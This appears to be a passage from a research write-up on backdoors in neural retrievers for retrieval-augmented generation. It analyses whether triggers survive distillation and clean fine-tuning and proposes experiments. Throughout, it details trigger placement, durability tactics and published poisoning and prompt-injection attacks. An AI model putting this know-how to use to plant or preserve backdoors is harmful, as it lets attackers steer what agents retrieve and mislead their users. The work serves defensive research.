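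*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) gives the most relevant figure for embedding matching. The attack still succeeded 69% of the time against a student trained from scratch to reproduce a poisoned encoder's embeddings.

### What decides transfer to a new retriever

For text, the best-supported explanation of whether a backdoor passes to the student is overlap between the trigger and the distillation data. The image exceptions fit a broader version of this rule. Image triggers share filters with ordinary photographs, so a student that copies the teacher on clean images may also copy part of its response to the trigger. A token such as "cf" has its own input vector, so the response can't transfer this way, and nothing would lead a student that starts from the official BERT to give that vector the attacker's meaning.

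Triggers made of common words are more likely to pass from teacher to student, unless the attacker has trained the teacher to ignore each word when it appears alone, as Li, Song and colleagues did with their two-token trigger. That training makes accidental activation less likely, but it should also remove most of the signal a student could learn from.

A single common word such as "author" will occur in the data in full. At the rates found in TriviaQA and MuSiQue, a set of 5,000 tickets would contain it 40 to 150 times. For each of those tickets, the result depends on how the team picks the candidate documents. Dubovikov and colleagues tried two ways of picking them with the teacher:

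- If the tickets have no labelled answers, the candidates are the teacher's 32 highest-scoring documents. A backdoored teacher would put the attacker's page first. Most of what their students learned from such lists came from treating the teacher's top document as the right answer, so a new student would learn to retrieve the attacker's page.
- If the tickets have labelled answers, the method discards any document that scores above 95% of the labelled one, because it may be another correct answer. With 0.85 for the attacker's page and 0.50 for the right one, the cut-off is 0.475 and the attacker's page drops out. The student would still learn the teacher's distorted scores for the remaining documents, which might pass on an untargeted form of the backdoor.

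The teacher and student don't seem to need similar architectures for a backdoor to pass between them. Wang and Zhao's backdoor passed between quite different image networks, and the French backdoor reached Mistral slightly more often than it reached a second Llama 2.

Evidence is mixed on whether students inherit more of a backdoor when they share the teacher's initial weights. Mansurov and colleagues' student models inherited more when they were the same size as the teacher: 69% against 19% for Qwen3, and 85.5% against 56.5% for Gemma, with the common-word trigger. But the same-size students presumably started from the same weights as the teacher before it was poisoned, so the effects of size and initial weights can't be separated, and most of the results come from a single training run. Llama 2 students resisted rare triggers even though their teachers belonged to the same family, so a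 common origin isn't enough to pass on a backdoor.

Initialising the student from the teacher's poisoned weights is a much more direct risk. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), a study of copying commercial embedding models, describes an earlier method that builds a BERT sentence encoder with fewer layers than its teacher and initialises it from the teacher. Such a student could receive a poisoned token vector before training began, and training it to match the backdoored teacher would not push that vector to change.

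### The missing experiment

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a backdoor in a text retriever survives distillation, with the retriever as either student or teacher. Research on watermarking may contain related results, since some watermarks for embedding services are deliberate backdoors meant to reappear in stolen copies.

A direct test could start with Xu and colleagues' E5 retriever, which returns the Pavia Cathedral passage when a query contains "author", and a second version with "cf" as the trigger. Researchers would train both retrievers as students on clean data, comparing margin regression and KL distillation from a cross-encoder, embedding matching with the original E5, and contrastive training alone. They would also use both retrievers as teachers for students that start from the official BERT, a clean E5, or the teacher's own lower layers.

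Each run would need three versions of the training set, with the trigger absent, at its natural rate, and in 5% of queries. The controls would be the same student with a clean teacher and with no teacher. After re-encoding the collection, the researchers would place the trigger at several positions in the query and record the cathedral passage's rank and its margin, corrected for the scale of the scores.

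Evidence from other models suggests opposite results for the two triggers. "Cf" should often survive in a backdoored student, because training on a clean teacher never corrects it, but it should not pass from a backdoored teacher to a fresh student that doesn't start from the attacker's weights. If enough training queries contain "author", that trigger should weaken in a backdoored student with a clean teacher and pass from a backdoored teacher to a fresh student.

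## Whether query or document triggers last longer

An attacker can put the trigger in the query or the document, or require it in both. The choice could affect how well the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, because queries are much shorter than documents, the two play different roles in the contrastive loss, and some teams retrain only the query encoder.

### What has to contain the trigger

A query-only trigger makes a query that contains it retrieve whatever the attacker chose, and the documents can be ordinary text. A document-only trigger makes a document that contains it rank high for ordinary queries. A two-sided trigger raises a document's score only when the query and the document each contain their part of it.

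Xu and colleagues put triggers only in queries. One of their backdoors promotes the cathedral passage, another ranks useful evidence lower, and a third returns passages that keep the agent searching. At its strongest setting, the third raised the average number of searches by 78 to 88%. All three work on an unchanged Wikipedia collection. CareAttack, by Liu and colleagues, also puts triggers only in queries, but it responds to 100 whole questions instead of a word.

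*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) uses a topic as the trigger. The attacker supplies fine-tuning data that links the topic to one planted document. After training, the retriever ranked that document first for 99 to 100% of questions about Alzheimer's disease and 97 to 98% of questions about nutrition, a broader topic with no single keyword. Although the attacker has to plant the document, this is still a query-only trigger because the document needs no special feature.

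Long and colleagues used grammatical errors in both queries and passages as their trigger. On Natural Questions, their backdoored retriever returned a planted, ungrammatical passage in the top five for 18.9% of queries with errors. For clean queries the rate was 0.5%, the same as for an unpoisoned retriever. In a smaller test, they had ChatGPT paraphrase the faulty queries, which cut the top-50 success rate from 15.3% to 1.3% although the planted passages kept their errors. Errors in the passages alone therefore have almost no effect. They don't report results for errors in the query alone.

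The code-search attack by Li and colleagues is also two-sided. It links a common query word, such as "file", to an identifier in the planted code, such as a variable name. (Their paper calls the query word the "target" and only the identifier the "trigger".) *TrojanRAG* is harder to classify. One version inserts a rare token three times into the query "and corresponding contexts", which suggests a two-sided trigger. Another uses an ordinary phrase in the query, such as "Can you tell me".

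None of these attacks plants a document-only trigger in an encoder. The most similar attacks change only a document and leave the encoder alone. Long and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses a clean retriever's gradients to write passages that the retriever will return for many different queries. *Phantom* (2024) generates a document that a clean retriever returns only when the query contains a phrase such as "LeBron James". Fine-tuning could make either attack fail if the attacker fitted the document to the old encoder, but the encoder has no backdoor to survive or fade.

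The attacks also need different kinds of access.

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | Control over the retriever | Access to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Query | Publishes altered weights | Must know its contents, but doesn't change them |
| Liu and colleagues | Query (chosen questions) | Edits the weights | Can use existing passages or plant new ones |
| Clop and Teglia | Query (topic) | Supplies the fine-tuning data | Plants one document |
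| Long and colleagues | Both | Poisons the training data | Plants 0.048% of the passages |
| Li and colleagues | Both | Publishes altered weights | Plants about 0.05% of the code snippets |
| *TrojanRAG* | Query, and apparently both in one version | Trains and publishes the retriever | Plants about five passages per poisoned query |
| *Phantom* | Query, with a document fitted to it | None | Plants a document |

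If only employees can edit the documentation team's manual, an outsider can't carry out any attack that requires a planted document. A private manual also makes a targeted query-only attack harder, because the attacker doesn't know which pages it contains. Both attacks become easier if the team adds replies from a public forum to its collection.

### Text length and pooling

The main argument for query triggers is that queries are short. In a mean-pooled text of $n$ tokens, let $t$ be the trigger's final vector and $m$ the average of the other tokens' final vectors. The text's embedding, before any scaling to length one, is

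$$
e = \frac{1}{n}\,t + \frac{n-1}{n}\,m
$$

The trigger accounts for 10% of the average in a 10-token query but only 0.7% in a 150-token passage, where the attacker would need 15 of the 150 tokens to be triggers to match its weight in the query. If $t$ and $m$ have the same length and are at right angles, one copy turns the query's embedding by 6.3 degrees and the passage's by 0.4. Adding three copies, as *TrojanRAG* does, gives the trigger 23% of the weight in a query that originally had 10 tokens and 2% in a passage that originally had 150.

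This proportion may not hold, because attention can carry information about the trigger into the other tokens' final vectors. Suppose the trigger changes its own final vector by one unit and every other token's by half a unit, all in the same direction. The pooled embedding then moves 0.55 units in the query and 0.50 in the passage, so length makes little difference.

However, it's harder for one token to dominate attention in a long text. An attention layer gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares of attention with the same exponential formula that InfoNCE uses. The table shows the trigger's share if every other token has a score of 0.

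| Trigger's attention score | Share in a 10-token query (%) | Share in a 150-token passage (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 45 | 5 |
| 4 | 86 | 27 |
| 6 | 98 | 73 |

If clean fine-tuning lowered the score from 6 to 4, the trigger would keep most of its influence in the query but lose nearly two thirds of it in the passage. A real encoder has many attention heads and layers, so the table only illustrates why the same amount of drift could weaken a trigger more in a long text. With first-token pooling, a trigger elsewhere in the text can affect the embedding only through attention.

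An attacker can compensate by training on long texts, as Yang and colleagues did with their one-vector backdoor in classifiers. Queries can also be long. The retriever that Xu and colleagues attacked receives the user's question joined to a query written by the search agent, so the trigger's share of the average shrinks as the agent writes more.

### How often clean training meets the trigger

Longer texts are also more likely to contain any given word. Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 tokens, and the team trains on 5,000 pairs, each with a 10-token query and a 150-token page. About 5 queries and 74 pages would contain the word. An ordinary word would therefore appear in more clean training examples as a document trigger than as a query trigger.

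The attacker can avoid that exposure more easily with a document trigger. A query trigger meant for ordinary users has to be something they type, and anything they type often is likely to occur in the team's tickets. A rare string such as "cf" avoids correction, but users will almost never type it. *TrojanRAG* therefore uses rare tokens for queries that the attacker submits and ordinary phrases for queries from other users. A document trigger doesn't have this conflict, because the attacker writes the document and can use a string that appears nowhere else.

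The trigger in Li and colleagues' attack combines a word in the query with an identifier in the code. The query word is common, so clean training would often correct its effect. The identifier is rare in ordinary code and more frequent in vulnerable code, so it would seldom appear in that training. Its effect should therefore last longer, but the attack needs both parts and would still fail if training removed the effect of the query word.

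When clean training does include a page with a document-only trigger, it can correct that page much more strongly than it would a triggered query. In a batch of 128 pairs, each page is the right answer for one query and a wrong answer for the other 127. The loss pushes the page away from each of those 127 queries in proportion to the page's share of that query's softmax weight. If the trigger gives the page a share of 0.9 for every query, the pushes add up to a weight of about 114, while the pull towards its own query has a weight of only 0.1. A triggered query has only one loss term in the batch, so its correction has a weight of at most 1.

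Because of Adam's rescaling, the page wouldn't move 114 times as fast, but its correction would dominate the batch. A team that mines hard negatives with the compromised retriever would also find this page near the top for many tickets and use it as a negative again. A two-sided trigger is less exposed because clean queries don't retrieve the triggered page. However, Long and colleagues found that poisoned passages weakened their attack when they served as negatives for other poisoned queries.

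This correction doesn't happen if the attacker adds the document after training and the document's trigger is absent from the clean data. The trigger can then fade only through drift in the encoder, like an unseen query trigger.

### Reaching many queries from one page

A document-only trigger probably starts with a smaller margin than a query-only one, because it has to place one page close to many different queries. A query trigger can, in principle, give every triggered query the same embedding as the attacker's page, for a cosine similarity of 1.

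There is a limit to how well it can do that. Let $q_1,\dots,q_N$ be the embeddings of a large number of queries, $\bar q$ their average, $c$ the average cosine similarity between pairs of them, and $d$ the page's embedding. With all the texts' embeddings scaled to length one,

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \cdot d \;=\; \bar q \cdot d \;\le\; \lVert \bar q \rVert \;\approx\; \sqrt{c}
$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the page's average similarity to the queries can't exceed about 0.71, so it would usually lose to the right pages if their similarity is 0.80. If $c$ is 0.75, the limit rises to 0.87, but the page's average lead would still be at most 0.07, which a little drift could remove.

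The limit is less strict for queries about a single topic, which have more similar embeddings. It also doesn't apply in the same way to DPR, which uses raw inner products. DPR's encoder can lengthen the page's vector, which raises the page's score for every query that already has a positive inner product with it. A document-only backdoor might therefore be easier to plant and more durable in DPR than in a retriever that uses cosine similarity.

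### Which encoder the team trains

The architecture determines which embeddings fine-tuning can change. The expectations in this table are inferences from the mechanisms above and apply to triggers that never appear in the clean data.

| Setup | Triggered query's embedding | Triggered page's embedding | Trigger expected to last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, pages re-encoded | Moves | Moves through the same weights | Probably the query's, because the text is shorter |
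| Separate encoders, both trained, pages re-encoded | Moves with the query encoder | Moves with the document encoder | Uncertain |
| Separate encoders, document encoder frozen | Moves | Doesn't move | Probably the document's |
| Document encoder trained, old index kept | Moves if the query encoder changes | Doesn't move unless the team adds or re-encodes the page | The document's, but only for old pages |

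In a shared encoder, training documents can change how the encoder processes a word that never appears in the training queries. If "author" appears often in the manual but never in a ticket, training on the manual's pages changes the word's input vector and the layers that process it. This adds to the drift but doesn't directly correct the query trigger, because no triggered query is paired with its right page. E5's "query" and "passage" prefixes may also teach the encoder to treat the same word differently in the two roles.

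With separate encoders, a backdoor may exist in only one of them. Replacing that encoder would remove the attack, but the replacement would need training to work with the other encoder. If both encoders start from the same poisoned BERT, neither is clearly more likely to keep the backdoor. DPR's document encoder processes about twice as many texts per batch as its query encoder, because of the hard negatives, but both take the same number of training steps.

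A two-sided trigger depends on the two encoders continuing to agree. Suppose the trigger adds a component of length $a$ to the query's embedding and one of length $b$ to the page's, with an angle $\varphi$ between them, and these components are at right angles to everything else. For a retriever that uses inner products, the trigger raises the score by

$$
a\,b\cos\varphi
$$

If clean fine-tuning shrinks both components to 80% of their original length, the boost falls to 64% of its original value. If the two directions also turn 30 degrees apart, 55% remains. Freezing the document encoder keeps the document component $b$ fixed, so 80% of the boost would remain if the query component shrank to 80% without turning. In a shared encoder, rotating the whole embedding space would turn both components together and leave the boost unchanged. Clean training requires separate encoders to stay aligned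 on ordinary text, but not on the trigger.

Freezing the document encoder protects a document trigger most. Clop and Teglia describe this as standard practice, and it avoids embedding the whole collection again, although DPR trains both encoders. Existing pages keep their vectors, and new pages go through the unchanged encoder. Fine-tuning the query encoder can still move queries away from the attacker's page. But it must also keep queries matched to the other pages, whose vectors are fixed, and this limits how much the queries can move as a group.

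A frozen document encoder also helps a query trigger, because it keeps the target page's embedding near where the trigger sends queries. Suppose a triggered query has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the attacker's page, an angle of about 32 degrees. If fine-tuning turns the query 10 degrees directly away from the page, the similarity falls to 0.75. If it also turns the page 10 degrees in the opposite direction, the similarity falls to 0.62. If a page needs a similarity of 0.70 to reach the top results, the attack would survive in the first case and fail in the second. The 30-epoch test by Xu and colleagues can't show how much this matters, because their backdoor was untargeted and didn't steer queries toward any single page.

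If fine-tuning has changed the document encoder, re-encoding the pages will change their vectors and may weaken a document trigger. Keeping the old index would protect the trigger in existing pages, but ordinary search would get worse if the new query encoder no longer matched the old vectors. The team might also edit its pages or split them differently when it rebuilds the index. A document trigger could then end up in a different passage from the text it was meant to promote, and a query trigger's target could change or disappear.

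### A direct comparison

None of these studies appears to compare query and document triggers after identical clean fine-tuning. A fair test would involve planting query-only, document-only and two-sided backdoors in separate copies of the same clean retriever. All three would use the same trigger string and promote the same page. Researchers would adjust the planting until the backdoors had similar margins, because backdoors with equal success rates could still differ greatly in how much drift they withstand.

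They would then fine-tune every copy on the same clean pairs, in the same order and with the same settings, and repeat this with several random seeds. One set of runs would use a shared encoder, another would use separate encoders and train both, and a third would freeze the document encoder. After each run, they would search a re-encoded index, and also the old one if the document encoder had changed. They would need four versions of the training data: one with no trigger, one with the trigger in some queries, one with it in some documents, and one with it in some of both.

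The most important variable to control is text length. Queries are usually short and documents long, so an ordinary comparison would confuse the effect of length with the effect of where the trigger is planted. The experiment should therefore also include triggers in 150-token queries and 10-token documents. If triggers in long queries faded as quickly as those in long documents, length would explain the difference better than whether the trigger was in a query or a document.

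The experiment also needs a clean retriever that goes through the same fine-tuning and searches the same collection, including the planted pages, because a planted page on the right subject can rank well without any backdoor. When Clop and Teglia planted ChatGPT-written passages about Alzheimer's disease without backdooring the retriever, one of them ranked first for 63% of questions on the topic in a small medical collection and 17% in a much larger general one. For nutrition, the rates were 14% and 6%. The experiment would also test the two-sided backdoor on a triggered query with an ordinary page and on an ordinary query with a triggered page.

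With separate encoders, researchers could trace the cause of any drop in the attacker's margin by pairing the fine-tuned query encoder with the original document encoder, then doing the reverse, and measuring the margin each time. If the margin shrank only with the fine-tuned query encoder, the changes to that encoder would be the cause. If it shrank only when both encoders were fine-tuned, the cause would be the two sets of changes combined.
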